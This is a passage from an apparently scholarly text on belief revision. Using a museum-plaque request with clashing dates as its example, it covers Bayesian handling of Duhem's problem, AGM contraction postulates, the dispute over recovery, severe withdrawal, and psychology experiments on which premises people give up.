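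Philosophers of science know the museum's difficulty as Duhem's problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem. Scientists always test a hypothesis together with background assumptions, so a failed prediction shows only that at least one of these is false. Bayesians, who represent confidence as probability, have tried to work out how much the failure should lower confidence in each. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis* compares two Bayesian models, by John Dorling and Michael Strevens, and favors Dorling's.

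In Dorling's example from astronomy, astronomers took a set of observations to confirm their theory until Adams corrected a mathematical error by Laplace. They then had to count the same observations against it. Dorling used probabilities to show that such a refutation can barely reduce confidence in a well-supported theory, because nearly all the blame falls on a less certain assumption. Strevens isolated the part of the change in confidence that comes only from learning that the hypothesis and the assumptions are not all true.

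The museum is a pure case of what Strevens isolated, because there is no observation, only premises that can't all be true. Suppose that, before anyone checks for conflicts, D, R, L and A are independently true with probabilities 0.8, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9. If D is false, both conflicts disappear whatever the other premises are. The probability of that is 0.2. If D is true, A must be false, and so must at least one of R and L. The probability of that is

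0.8 × 0.1 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.9) = 0.0116.

These are the only possibilities left, so the probability that D is false is

0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.0116) ≈ 0.945.

D is almost certainly false, because it started as the least certain premise and keeping it requires two other mistakes. The result changes if the system starts out almost sure of D, perhaps because the employee has the founding deed. If D starts at 0.99, the probability that it is false is only about 0.41. D is equally likely to be true or false if it starts at about 0.986.

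| Premise | Before | After, if D starts at 0.8 | After, if D starts at 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D | 0.8 or 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| R | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| L | 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| A | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.37 |

The last column shows that D, R and L are each more likely true than false, but they contradict each other, so a system can't simply keep every premise above one half. It has to compare whole combinations. The most probable one, at about 39%, is that Ruiz founded the museum in 1950 and the employee is wrong about her death and the anniversary. The next, at about 32%, is that only D is false, and neither combination is likely enough to cast in bronze.

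Comparing whole combinations also justifies the smallest-total rule. If the premises are independent, each is more likely true than false, and each premise's weight is the logarithm of its odds, then the most probable consistent combination is the one whose false premises have the smallest total weight. A premise with probability 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1 and a weight of about 2.2, and one with probability 0.99 has a weight of about 4.6. L and A together weigh 4.4, just less than D at 0.99, so they go. If D's probability were 0.8, it would weigh 1.4 and would go instead.

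The weak point is the assumption that errors in L and A are independent, since the employee may have copied both from the same unreliable leaflet. In the extreme case where they are either both right or both wrong, the probability that both are wrong is 0.1 instead of 0.01. With D at 0.8, the probability that D is false then drops from 0.945 to about 0.71. Two errors with a common cause are closer to one error than to two, but neither a hitting set nor a sum of weights accounts for this unless the designer builds it in.

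Critics of the Bayesian models object that Duhem asked which claim is false, while the calculation gives only how much an agent should doubt each claim, given the agent's initial doubts. That is fair, and the museum example shows how much the starting point matters, since changing one number from 0.8 to 0.99 changes the plaque. But every ranking needs starting judgments, and probabilities can at least be checked, for example by counting how often museum staff get their founding dates wrong.

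### Where the ranks could come from

Gärdenfors ranked beliefs by explanatory power and informational value. An agent that has to choose between a law of nature and a single fact should generally keep the law, because the law explains more. By the same reasoning, if D, R or L conflicts with the general truth that founders have to be alive, the agent should keep the general truth. These criteria do little to rank the four premises against one another. D is arguably slightly more informative, since T follows from it, but a false date has just as many consequences as a true one.

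The reliability of the source is a better guide. Pollock and Gillies use it to break the tie in the windowless room. If the listener trusts one informant more than the other, they should believe that one. But all the museum's premises come from one employee, so rating the employee can't rank them. The ranking therefore depends on the source behind each premise, such as a deed for the founding, a gravestone for the death or a printed program for the anniversary, and the request mentions none of these.

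Without them, a system can estimate how easily a person in the employee's position could be wrong. Someone who works at a museum probably knows the founder's name and is more likely to get a year wrong. L is in the same sentence as W, the false date for the end of the war, which is some reason to doubt the employee's memory of that period. These common-sense guesses would put R at the top, where the weights above put D.

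A system could also rank premises by how much harm a mistake would do. Doyle argues that rational revision should weigh the costs and benefits of beliefs, as an economist would. The examples show that this can lead far from the truth. Winston Smith in Orwell's *1984* is better off not knowing certain facts, because he will be tortured if he reveals them, and many people would be happier not knowing that a spouse is unfaithful. A system that ranked premises by such benefits might keep R because the employee would be upset to lose the founder's name. It is safer to consider these consequences when choosing what the system prints, but not when judging what is true. Naming the wrong founder would be embarrassing, which is a good reason to check R but not evidence about who founded the museum.

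Doyle also lists possible criteria that favor beliefs that are more specific, more recent, longer held, more probable or from a higher authority. Recency and long standing conflict, and most of the criteria leave some pairs of premises unranked. In a well-known example, one might expect Quakers to be pacifists and Republicans not to be, but Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Specificity doesn't rank these two expectations, because neither group contains the other. Doyle uses voting theory to prove that no method for combining such partial rankings satisfies every condition one would want, so a designer has to decide which condition to give up.

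### Rott's two dogmas

Textbooks and papers on belief revision often present two maxims as the basis of the theory: change as little as possible, and give up the least entrenched beliefs. Rott calls them dogmas because, in his view, theorists recite them but their theories don't follow them. He says he has recited them too.

Suppose a system that tries to change its beliefs as little as possible believes that the museum opened in 1950, then learns that it didn't. It could accept this and add nothing, or it could accept this and also start believing, for no reason, that the museum stands on the Moon. The first, sensible revision seems to be the smaller change, but neither set of changes contains the other. Because the system believed the museum opened in 1950, it also believed "the museum opened in 1950 or stands on the Moon". The sensible revision loses that belief, while the absurd one keeps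 it. The absurd revision adds the belief that the museum stands on the Moon, which the sensible one doesn't.

Rott proves that any two different revisions of a logically closed belief set both count as minimal if they contradict its old beliefs, so the maxim of minimal change can't be used to choose between them.

His argument against dropping the least entrenched beliefs uses an example that fits the museum. Suppose the system believes that Ruiz founded the museum and that it did not open in 1935, and that it ranks three of its beliefs like this, from lowest to highest:

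1. Ruiz founded the museum.
2. If Ruiz founded the museum, it did not open in 1935.
3. If the museum opened in 1935, Ruiz founded it.

The system now learns that the museum did open in 1935. The two lower beliefs together imply that it didn't, so one of them must go. According to the maxim, it should be the belief that Ruiz was the founder. AGM revision keeps that belief and drops the conditional ranked above it, because the highest belief survives and, combined with the news about 1935, implies that Ruiz was the founder.

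The standard postulates allow what Rott calls amnesic revision, in which the agent keeps only the new sentence and its consequences. A system could replace 1941 with 1945 as the end of the war, discard everything about Ruiz and the museum, and still satisfy every postulate.

Rott considers four defenses of the maxims:

- *Minimal change concerns contraction.* When an agent only gives something up, a smaller loss is clearly a smaller change. Rott answers that the comparison fails again once the agent adds the new sentence, because it brings new beliefs with it.
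- *The theorems show that AGM agents minimize something.* They move to the nearest worlds in Grove's spheres, for example. Rott answers that this minimizing is only one step in the procedure, and that calling the worlds "near" needs an argument of its own. Mathematically, one could reverse the order and call them the furthest.
- *The agent should change its ranking as little as possible.* This gives a precise meaning to minimal change, but it treats recent information badly. An agent who learns that Fred is a bird, then that Fred is red, and then that Fred is not a bird ends up no longer believing that Fred is red.
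- *Only true beliefs are worth preserving.* An agent that minimized its loss of true beliefs would have to end up with an opinion on every question whatsoever. A correction also nearly always costs some truths. An employee who wrongly believes in 1950 also believes "the museum opened in 1950 or has a garden", which is true if there is a garden, and may lose that belief along with the date.

These answers are strong against logically closed belief sets, but they depend on closure. Nobody would list "the museum opened in 1950 or has a garden" as a premise. With a finite list, a system can count the premises it loses and drop the lowest-ranked premise in each conflict without another sentence restoring it. The maxims then work as stated, but their results depend on every arbitrary choice made in writing the list, as the case of T showed.

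*Reason maintenance and belief revision* offers another reply, which also bears on closed sets. It notes that the size of a change need not be a count of beliefs, and that Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson deliberately avoided committing themselves to any one measure. That protects the theory from Rott's comparison of sets, but it means conceding that "minimal" has no content until someone supplies a measure. Rott is criticizing the account theorists give of their own rules, and he takes no position on whether people should be conservative about their beliefs.

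### Pollock's objection that the ranking has no basis

The theory starts from an entrenchment ordering, but Pollock and Gillies think an account of which belief to drop should start from the reasons for holding each one. They remark that an entrenchment ordering might be a matter of logic but "could also be taken to reflect personal preferences", and preferences don't justify beliefs.

In their theory, implemented in a program called OSCAR, beliefs rest on arguments that begin with perception, and each argument is as strong as its weakest link. When several undefeated arguments support a belief, the belief is as justified as the strongest of them makes it. A reason can be defeated in two ways. Suppose a wall looks red. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the wall isn't red. An undercutting defeater is a reason to stop trusting the appearance, such as learning that red lamps light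 the room, and it leaves open whether the wall is red.

In the museum example, suppose the system has accepted 1935 as the opening year because of the 40th anniversary party in 1975, and new information then shows that the party celebrated an older collection. This removes the reason for 1935 but isn't evidence that the museum opened in some other year. A bare list of ranked beliefs doesn't record that 1935 rested on the party, so nothing would prompt the system to reconsider it.

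Claims that the system doesn't believe can also affect what it should believe. In another of their examples, Smith and Jones are equally reliable and each accuses the other of lying. A listener shouldn't conclude that Smith is a liar, but if Smith then says that it is raining, the listener shouldn't believe it, because the unresolved accusation still counts against Smith. An entrenchment ranking can't reflect this, since Minimality gives the same lowest rank to everything the agent doesn't believe.

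Defenders of AGM can answer that the theory deliberately leaves the source of the ranking open, so Pollock's theory could supply it. In Pollock's theory an argument is as strong as its weakest link, and in AGM a conjunction is as entrenched as its weaker part, so degrees of justification could serve as the ranks of the listed premises. A system would then rank D by the strength of the best evidence for 1950.

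This answers the objection that the ranking is a matter of taste, but it doesn't handle undercutting, which changes the ranks whenever new evidence arrives. To handle it, the system has to store the reasons with the premises, as Doyle's truth maintenance system does with its justifications, and recompute the ranks each time.

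## Removing several premises without losing the rest

Suppose the ranking picks out D, the founding in 1950, and a reference book refutes W, the claim that the Second World War ended in 1941. The system must then remove these two premises from the museum request and keep the other three: R (Ruiz as founder), L (her death in 1941) and A (the 40th anniversary in 1975). It can go wrong by repeating a rejected premise in different words in the reply, or by removing sound premises too. The AGM postulates for contraction address both mistakes.

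### What the postulates demand of a reply

The postulates apply to belief sets. The request as typed contains a contradiction, from which every sentence follows, so its belief set is useless. For the same reason, the system can't remove only W. If it crosses out W but leaves D and A, W still follows from them.

Suppose the system has already given up D. The premises R, L, W and A are consistent with one another, and K is the belief set that contains them and their consequences. The general truths about founders and anniversaries count as part of the logic. K doesn't include the 1945 date, which the system knows but the user didn't mention. The system now has to contract K by W.

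*Closure.* The result must contain everything that follows from it. In symbols, K ÷ p = Cn(K ÷ p), where Cn(X) is the set of all consequences of X. A reply that keeps A must also accept that the museum opened in 1935. A plaque that gives 1975 as the 40th anniversary but lists the founding date as unknown breaks this rule.

*Success.* If p isn't a logical truth, the result must not contain it. This rule is easy to break by accident. A reply could delete W, the claim about the war, but still say in one line that Ruiz died in 1941 and in another that she died in the year the war ended. Those two lines together imply W.

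Under *inclusion*, contraction adds nothing, so K ÷ p ⊆ K. A reply that removes W and changes the year of Ruiz's death to 1945 breaks this rule, because the employee never gave that year for her death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that people usually give up a belief because they have learned something, so the result should arguably contain what they learned. AGM adds the 1945 date in a later step.

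*Vacuity.* If K doesn't contain p, giving up p changes nothing. If the employee asks the system not to claim that the mayor opened the museum, and the request never included that claim, a system that rewrites the plaque anyway and loses the anniversary breaks this rule.

*Extensionality* requires that K ÷ p = K ÷ q whenever p and q are logically equivalent. Since 1935 + 90 = 2025, "the museum opened in 1935" is equivalent to "the museum turned 90 in 2025", so withdrawing either sentence should leave the same plaque. A system breaks this rule if withdrawing one sentence removes only the date, while withdrawing the other also removes the founder.

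The *recovery* rule is meant to keep losses small. If a system gives up p and then adds it again, it should get all its old beliefs back: K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p. A system breaks this rule if it discards everything about the museum along with W and still has no belief about the founder after someone restores W.

Two further postulates cover conjunctions. Suppose the employee says that R and A aren't both right, without saying which is wrong.

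Under *conjunctive overlap*, a belief that would survive giving up p, and would also survive giving up q, must survive giving up "p and q". Formally, (K ÷ p) ∩ (K ÷ q) ⊆ K ÷ (p ∧ q). If the system would keep L after giving up R, and would also keep L after giving up A, it must keep L after giving up "R and A".

*Conjunctive inclusion* requires that if the system drops p when giving up "p and q", it loses at least everything it would have lost by giving up p: if p ∉ K ÷ (p ∧ q), then K ÷ (p ∧ q) ⊆ K ÷ p. Suppose that on hearing only that A was wrong, the system would also stop believing that the museum held a party in 1975. It then breaks this rule if it drops A when giving up a conjunction containing A but still believes the party took place.

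These eight postulates allow a system to doubt R even when only W is false. Full meet contraction, the most cautious kind they allow, keeps only the beliefs in K that follow from the negation of W. R doesn't follow from it, so the system gives up R. It still keeps "if the war ended in 1941, Ruiz founded the museum", so adding W again brings R back, which is all that recovery requires. Fermé (1999), in *Revising the AGM Postulates*, asks how recovery can guarantee minimal change if both the largest and the smallest of these contractions satisfy it. The postulates rule out many bad replies, but whether unrelated premises survive depends on which contraction someone chooses.

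### Remainders and partial meet contraction

That choice is easier to follow on the short list D, R, L, A, with W already gone. The system wants to give up the contradiction. A remainder is a part of the list that doesn't imply the unwanted sentence but would imply it if any other premise from the list joined it. Here the remainders are the largest consistent parts:

- {R, L, A}
- {D, L}
- {D, R}

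Each remainder is the set of premises left after removing a minimal hitting set. A selection function picks the best remainder or remainders, and the system keeps only the premises common to all those selected. This is partial meet contraction, from the 1985 paper by Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson.

| Remainders selected | Premises kept | What the plaque can carry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| {R, L, A} | R, L, A | Ruiz as founder, 1935, her death in 1941 |
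| {D, L} and {D, R} | D | 1950, without a founder |
| {R, L, A} and {D, R} | R | Ruiz as founder, without dates |
| All three | None | Nothing from these premises |

Picking a single remainder is called maxichoice contraction. It works well on a short list but badly on a belief set, where it keeps too much. Rott and Pagnucco (1997), in *Severe Withdrawal (and Recovery)*, note that an agent who revised this way would end up with an opinion on every question the language can express. Picking all the remainders is called full meet contraction, and it can leave very little, as the last row shows.

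By the representation theorem, an operation on a belief set is a partial meet contraction if and only if it satisfies the six postulates from closure to recovery. Such a contraction also satisfies the two postulates for conjunctions if and only if a transitive preference determines which remainders count as best. Contraction based on an entrenchment ordering produces exactly the operations that satisfy all eight postulates.

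### Two tests for needless loss

Belief bases don't satisfy recovery in general, so theorists use other postulates to prevent needless losses. For a base B, relevance states that if the system drops a premise q in order to give up p, there must be a set B′ such that

B ÷ p ⊆ B′ ⊆ B, p ∉ Cn(B′) and p ∈ Cn(B′ ∪ {q}).

In words, one can start from the premises the system kept, perhaps restore some of the others it dropped, and reach a set that implies p only when q is added. Core-retainment has the same form but doesn't require B′ to contain the premises the system kept. It is enough that q would help to imply p in some part of the original list.

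In the museum example, suppose a system gives up both D and R and keeps L and A, as the method that He and colleagues tested could do when it breaks one conflict at a time. Core-retainment allows the loss of R, because D and L are consistent and adding R makes them contradictory. Relevance doesn't allow it, because any test has to start from L and A, and R is consistent with them. D can't be added first, because it contradicts A.

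An operation on a base is a partial meet contraction exactly when it satisfies success, inclusion, relevance and uniformity. Uniformity requires that if exactly the same parts of the list imply two sentences, removing either sentence gives the same result. Replacing relevance with core-retainment characterizes kernel contraction, which removes at least one member of each minimal conflict. Every partial meet contraction on a base is therefore a kernel contraction, but a kernel contraction can remove more than necessary.

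On the list R, L, W, A, both tests protect R when only W is false, because adding R to a part of the list that doesn't imply W never makes that part imply it. On belief sets, however, the tests are weaker than they look. Fermé and Hansson (2018) explain in *Criticism of the Model* that, given the other basic postulates, relevance and core-retainment are each equivalent to recovery on belief sets. Because the belief set contains W, it also contains "if Ruiz founded the museum, the war ended in 1941", a conditional nobody would put on a list of premises. R and this conditional together imply W, so R counts as having helped to imply it.

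A designer can approximate relevance by trying to put each removed premise back, since any premise whose removal fails the relevance test can return without reviving the conflict. But this check is stricter than relevance. If the system has good evidence for 1950 and can't choose between R and L, relevance allows it to drop both. The check would restore whichever premise it tried first, so the order of the list would decide whether the founder's name appears.

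### Package and choice contraction

The postulates so far cover giving up one sentence. *A survey of multiple contractions* (Fuhrmann and Hansson, 1994) extends them to a set of sentences and distinguishes package contraction, which removes every sentence in the set, from choice contraction, which removes at least one.

Package contraction suits premises that are each false. Suppose the employee had also written that Peru became independent in 1921 instead of 1821. Both that claim and W would have to be removed, because removing only one would leave a falsehood on the plaque. Choice contraction suits a joint conflict such as {D, R, L}, where removing one premise is enough. Using package contraction on this conflict would strip the plaque of its founder and both dates.

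For a finite set, choice contraction is the same as giving up the conjunction of its members. The conjunction of D, R and L is a contradiction, so giving it up means making the whole list consistent. The remainders are the three listed above. The system can't resolve the conflict in {D, R, L} first and leave {D, A} for later, because the remaining contradiction would still imply D, R and L.

Package contraction doesn't reduce to giving up one sentence. Contracting by "p or q" removes both p and q, since either would imply it, but it also removes "p or q" itself. Suppose the employee claims that Ruiz was a founder and that the mayor was a founder, and the list also contains a line from the museum's minutes that at least one of them was. Then the evidence for each claim turns out to be forged. A package contraction removes both claims and can keep the line from the minutes, so the plaque might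 say "founded by Ana Ruiz or the mayor". Giving up "Ruiz or the mayor was a founder" would remove that line too. Chandler and Booth (2025) report in *Parallel Belief Contraction via Order Aggregation* that no other combination of the two sentences with "and", "or" and "not" would work in general either.

Removing the sentences one after another has a different defect. Suppose the system has drafted a plaque from R, L and A, where A ranks lowest and L highest. The employee then withdraws two sentences, "Ana Ruiz opened the museum in 1935" and "Its founder, Ana Ruiz, died in 1941". The first depends on R and A, and the second depends on R and L.

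- If the system gives up the sentence about 1935 first, it drops A. To give up the sentence about her death it then drops R, and only L is left.
- If the system gives up the sentence about her death first, it drops R. The sentence about 1935 goes automatically, so L and A both stay, and the plaque can still give 1935 as the founding year.

The order in which someone mentions two mistakes is a poor reason to lose the founding year. Hansson (2010), in *Multiple and iterated contraction reduced to single-step single-sentence contraction*, finds that the result of successive contractions in his framework unavoidably depends on their order, and concludes that it is often better to handle several inputs as one change. Withdrawing the two sentences together leaves two possible remainders, {L, A} and {R}. A preference for losing one premise rather than two selects {L, A}, whichever mistake was mentioned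 first.

Spohn (2010), in *Multiple contraction revisited*, proposes a simple way to avoid choosing an order, which is to carry out each contraction separately from the same starting point and keep only the beliefs that survive all of them. Chandler and Booth also favor this approach, and prove that if the single contractions satisfy the six basic postulates, the combined one satisfies natural generalizations of them. But the approach can remove more than necessary. In the example above, one contraction removes A and the other removes R, so the result contains neither, although removing R alone would have been enough. Its advantage is that it treats the two withdrawn sentences equally, which may be right if the employee is as unsure of the anniversary as of the founder.

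Chandler and Booth also show why a system should register each belief being given up, even one that is already gone. In their example, someone believes that Alfred and Barry are both guilty. If they give up the belief about Barry, they also lose the one about Alfred, but they still think that if Barry is guilty, Alfred is too. If they explicitly give up both beliefs, they can lose that conditional too. This case counts against a principle, tentatively suggested by Fuhrmann and Hansson, under which explicitly giving up the second belief would remove nothing more.

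The system also has to search for conflicts with all the withdrawn sentences together. *Multiple Kernel Contraction* (Fermé, Saez and Sanz, 2003) defines a package kernel as a minimal part of the list that implies at least one of the unwanted sentences. Suppose the list is D and R, and the employee withdraws both R and "Ruiz founded a museum in 1950". Separately, these sentences have the kernels {R} and {D, R}. As a package they have only {R}, because {D, R} is no longer minimal. A system that collected the kernels separately could drop D as well as R, but one that used package kernels would have no reason to drop D.

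### The dispute over recovery

Recovery is the most disputed of the postulates. Suppose the employee says only that Ana Ruiz founded the museum in 1950 (q), which implies that Ruiz founded a museum (p). The employee then hears that the local archive is unreliable and withdraws p. The system has to give up q as well, because q implies p.

A month later, a letter shows that Ruiz founded a museum in Lima, a different one from the employee's (call this r). Because r implies p, adding r brings back everything that adding p would, and by recovery that includes q. The system now believes that Ruiz founded the employee's museum in 1950, though its only new evidence is a letter about another museum.

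The cause is that the conditional "if Ruiz founded a museum, she founded this one in 1950" (p → q) survived the contraction. Every remainder contains it. If some beliefs X together with p → q implied p, then X alone would imply (p → q) → p, which is logically equivalent to p. Dropping p → q therefore never helps to remove p, and partial meet contraction drops only beliefs whose removal helps.

Grove's possible-worlds model explains this less formally. To stop believing p, an AGM agent adds worlds in which Ruiz founded no museum. The only worlds in which she founded one are still the old ones, where she founded the employee's museum in 1950. When the letter rules out the worlds without a museum, only the old ones are left.

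Hansson's best-known counterexample has a similar structure. A reader believes from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, learns that the book is a novel, and gives up the belief that she had a child. If the reader then learns from a reliable source that she did have a child, recovery brings back the beliefs that she had a son and that she had a daughter. The logician Reinhard Niederée found stranger consequences. Suppose someone who believes that Ruiz was a founder gives up "Ruiz or the mayor was a founder". If they then learn that the mayor was a founder, recovery makes them believe that Ruiz was one too. If they instead learn that Ruiz wasn't a founder, recovery makes them believe that the mayor wasn't either.

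Recovery does fit some cases. Fermé and Hansson describe someone who feels for a latchkey in the usual pocket, doesn't find it and stops believing they have it. Half a second later, the person finds the key and returns to exactly the beliefs they had before. An employee who briefly mislays the founding deed would expect the same.

Makinson defends recovery by arguing that the counterexamples depend on someone believing one thing only because of another, which a belief set doesn't record. In a "naked" theory without such reasons, he argues, recovery is acceptable. Hansson replies that real beliefs always come with reasons, so naked theories offer no examples in favor of recovery either. For a chatbot, Hansson's reply seems stronger. The employee believed Ruiz founded a museum only because they believed she founded this one, and any sensible reading of the withdrawal takes that into account.

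In *Recovery recovered* (2000), Glaister argues that the counterexamples misidentify what the person gave up. The reader of the novel gave up not only "Cleopatra had a child" but also "if she had a daughter, she had a son" and its converse, so the right model is a multiple contraction by all three sentences. In the Ruiz case, this means a package contraction by p and p → q, after which the letter from Lima restores p but not q. This saves the postulate, but the system must work out that the employee was also withdrawing a conditional they never stated.

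A belief base avoids the problem without any such guess. The base contains q, and p only follows from it. Giving up p removes q, and p → q was never in the base, so the letter brings back only p. The drawback is that q also stays out when the withdrawal itself was a mistake. If the employee writes "sorry, she did found a museum after all", the base gets p back but not q. A system can handle this by saving the earlier base and restoring it when the user cancels a withdrawal, rather than relying on the logic of contraction to reverse the change.

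### Contraction without recovery

Those who keep belief sets need another limit on what a contraction may remove. Levi argued that agents should preserve valuable information rather than information as such, and his construction satisfies every basic postulate except recovery. But it allows an agent that gives up any belief to discard everything except the logical truths.

Under severe withdrawal, the rule from the discussion of entrenchment that drops the "or", an agent giving up a belief p keeps another belief only if it ranks strictly above p. Rott and Pagnucco defend the rule by a principle of equal treatment, which holds that if two possible worlds are equally plausible, an agent who admits one should admit the other. AGM contraction admits the most plausible worlds in which p is false but leaves out equally plausible new worlds in which p is true, such as one where Ruiz founded a different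 museum.

Severe withdrawal solves the Lima case if the employee is surer that Ruiz founded some museum (p) than that she founded this one in 1950 (q). Because q is equivalent to p together with p → q, its rank is the lower of their two ranks. If q ranks below p, then p → q must rank as low as q. Severe withdrawal therefore drops the conditional, and the letter doesn't revive q. If p and q have the same rank, the conditional may survive, and q can return.

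This rule has the defect noted earlier, expulsiveness, which means that giving up one belief can remove an unrelated one. With R ranked above L and A, withdrawing the founder's name also removes her date of death and the anniversary. Rott and Pagnucco call this a "bitter pill" that anyone who accepts their principles has to swallow. For a system that has to save as much of a plaque as it can, expulsiveness is a worse fault than the one the rule fixes, since withdrawals are common and coincidences like the letter from Lima are rare.

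Lindström and Rabinowicz suggested that a reasonable contraction should lie between AGM contraction and severe withdrawal, and several theorists have studied operations in that range. Fermé's semi-contraction starts from an AGM contraction and removes one more conditional, which a selection function chooses. If it chooses p → q, the letter from Lima doesn't bring back q. Adding q itself restores everything, so semi-contraction still satisfies a weaker principle, proxy recovery, which requires that some sentence in the old belief set bring the rest back, though it needn't be the one the agent gave up. Fermé, Garapa, Nayak and colleagues (2024) study ring withdrawals, which also lie between the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia's 2026 revision still lists finding a plausible contraction for belief sets that doesn't satisfy recovery as an open problem.

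Severe withdrawal is still used, however. *Suspending Judgement* (Baltag, Fiutek and Smets, 2026) uses it as one of three contractions to model how individuals or groups suspend a belief, and gives complete axioms for all three.

### Replacing a premise

The dispute matters much less when the system replaces what it removed. To revise its beliefs, the system gives up the negation of the new sentence and then adds the sentence, a rule called the Levi identity. When the system gives up W, an AGM contraction leaves behind conditionals that begin "if the war ended in 1941". These are trivially true once the system accepts that the war ended in 1945, so they can't restore any of the removed beliefs. Rott and Pagnucco prove that every AGM contraction has exactly one severe withdrawal that leads to the same revisions. For a single correction, a designer can therefore use either the contraction or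 its matching withdrawal and get the same plaque.

With a belief base, you can remove the old claim and add the new one in either order. Internal revision removes the new sentence's negation first, while external revision adds the new sentence first and then repairs the list. In external revision, the list temporarily contains both 1941 and 1945. A base can be repaired from that state, but a belief set can't, because a contradiction makes it contain every sentence. The two orders obey different postulates, and neither is a special case of the other.

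When several corrections arrive together, removing the negation of each may not be enough. Suppose the system believes that the museum had only one founder but has no view on who it was, and the employee then says that Ruiz and the mayor both founded it. The system believes neither "Ruiz wasn't a founder" nor "the mayor wasn't a founder", but it does believe that at least one of them is true, so it must give up that belief before accepting both corrections. The general form of the Levi identity removes the negations and every "or" combination of them before it adds the corrections.

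For a single change, recovery affects the plaque only where the system removes a claim without replacing it. It makes no difference to the line about the war, which gets a new date. It could matter if the system removed Ruiz's name without naming another founder and a later message included something else about her.

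## What people and language models do when premises clash

The postulates describe reasonable changes of belief, but neither people nor language models learn to reason from them. Psychologists have tested since the 1990s which premises people give up when a contradiction appears, and computer scientists now run similar tests on models. The museum request involves both a model and a person, because the model has to propose a repair and the employee has to decide whether to accept it.

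### The rule or the fact

In most of the experiments on people, a participant accepts a rule, "if p then q", and a fact, p, concludes q, and then learns that q is false. In the museum's case, the rule might be that anyone who founded the museum in 1950 was alive that year. The fact is that Ruiz founded it in 1950, and the participant then learns that she died in 1941. The participant can doubt either that she founded it in 1950 or that the rule holds, perhaps because she left the money in her will.

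Gärdenfors's criterion of explanatory power favors keeping the rule, since a law explains more than a single fact. *Belief Change as Propositional Update* (Elio and Pelletier, 1997) found that participants mostly favored the fact. In its first experiment, 120 people at the University of Alberta each solved two problems of this kind. Half the participants read problems in nonsense symbols, and half read science fiction. In one story, any ancient ruin with a force field has aliens called Pylons living in it, and the tallest ruin has no Pylons, so it has no force field. Participants then learned that it does have one. They chose among three ways of reconciling this with what they had read, all of which accepted the new information.

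| What the participant gave up | Learned not-q, symbols | Learned not-q, stories | Learned p, symbols | Learned p, stories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The fact | 25% | 14% | 33% | 17% |
| The rule, with the fact now uncertain | 38% | 29% | 38% | 54% |
| The rule only | 37% | 58% | 28% | 29% |

Overall, 22% kept the rule and gave up the fact. People choosing at random would have kept the rule 33% of the time, because two of the three options dropped it. With symbols, participants kept it about 29% of the time, which is close to chance, so the clear preference for dropping the rule came from the stories.

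The third experiment is more convincing because participants had only two options. Thirty-five students read everyday problems, such as one about a university photography club. They accepted the rule that a club funded by student fees that also charges dues will admit non-students, and they accepted that this club gets student fees and charges dues. Then they learned from its by-laws that it admits only students. Across the versions of this problem, 82% of the choices gave up the rule rather than the claim about the club's funding.

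Another problem in that experiment is relevant to T, the claim that the museum turned 75 in 2025, which the employee inferred from the founding date. Participants accepted "if c then h", "if h then m" and c, and then learned that h was false. Nothing contradicted m, but it had lost its support. In 81% of the choices, participants stopped believing m and marked it as uncertain, as they would when revising a belief base. Giving up m removes more beliefs than the contradiction requires. Elio and Pelletier suggest that people pay more attention to which beliefs depend on which than to how many beliefs they change. In two further experiments, participants followed none of four formal definitions of minimal change.

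These results don't show that people give laws little weight. A photography club's admission policy isn't a law of nature, and checking the by-laws can refute it. The participants also had to accept the new information as true. Elio and Pelletier point out that outside the laboratory, people often ignore, reject or reinterpret evidence that contradicts their beliefs.

### What makes a rule easy to give up

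Politzer and Carles (2001), in *Belief Revision and Uncertain Reasoning*, doubted that the word "if" was responsible. They gave 80 business students in Paris four kinds of argument about a fictional planet. Two had a conditional premise, one had an "or" premise, and one had a "not both" premise. Each problem paired one of these compound premises with a plain premise stated by a different speaker. The table shows how many students questioned only the compound premise and how many only the plain one.

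| Compound premise | Plain premise | Questioned the compound | Questioned the plain one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If P then Q | P | 37 | 21 |
| If P then Q | Not Q | 48 | 15 |
| P or Q | Not P | 37 | 24 |
| Not both P and Q | P | 46 | 18 |

The compound premise was less secure in all four, although the difference for "or" fell just short of statistical significance. Politzer and Carles conclude that people doubt it because it connects two claims and so has more chances to be wrong. This can't be a general rule of probability, since "Ruiz or the mayor founded the museum" is safer than "Ruiz founded the museum", but it may describe how people look for errors.

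The students could also choose between denying a premise and merely doubting it. They chose doubt 78% of the time and denial 17%. Doubt suits the museum example, where nobody has shown that the 1950 date is false, so "probably not 1950" is a more accurate belief than "not 1950".

Content mattered even more than form. In a second experiment, 36 psychology students saw pairs of rules with the same conclusion, such as "if the teacher is absent, the lecture will be canceled" and "if a chair is lacking, the lecture will be canceled". They questioned the implausible rules 91% of the time and the plausible ones 44% of the time. All the rules were conditionals, so a ranking based only on logical form can't explain the difference.

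Elio (1996), in *On the epistemic entrenchment of different types of knowledge expressed as conditionals*, compared rules expressing promises, familiar and unfamiliar definitions, and causal claims, and found that the type of knowledge affected how often people gave the rule up. For causal claims, the number of things that could stop the cause from having its effect also mattered. "If the trigger was pulled, then the gun fired" has many such disabling conditions, such as an empty chamber, while the rule that someone who holds a glass barehanded leaves fingerprints on it has few. Politzer and Carles report that in Elio's later studies people tended to keep rules with few disabling conditions and give up those with many, though the pattern was weaker in some of the tests.

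This brings people's behavior closer to Gärdenfors's view. A law of nature has few exceptions, so it would be hard to give up under either account. The museum's rules also differ in how many exceptions they have. Subtracting 40 from 1975 has none. The rule that a founder has to be alive has one that people can easily think of, a bequest. The rule that a museum counts anniversaries from its own opening has several, since it might count from an older collection, a charter or a previous building. A designer could use this to decide which rules to protect and which to list as premises that can be given up.

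### When people have to find the clash themselves

In *Why Believability Cannot Explain Belief Revision*, Hasson and Johnson-Laird (2003) think participants in these experiments gave up the rule because they didn't have to work out whether the premises clashed. The researchers gave 32 Princeton undergraduates a rule and a fact from different speakers, for example that if the experiment followed procedure, the helium is liquid, and that the experiment did follow procedure. When participants saw only these two statements, 19 tended to find the fact more believable, 4 the rule, and 9 neither.

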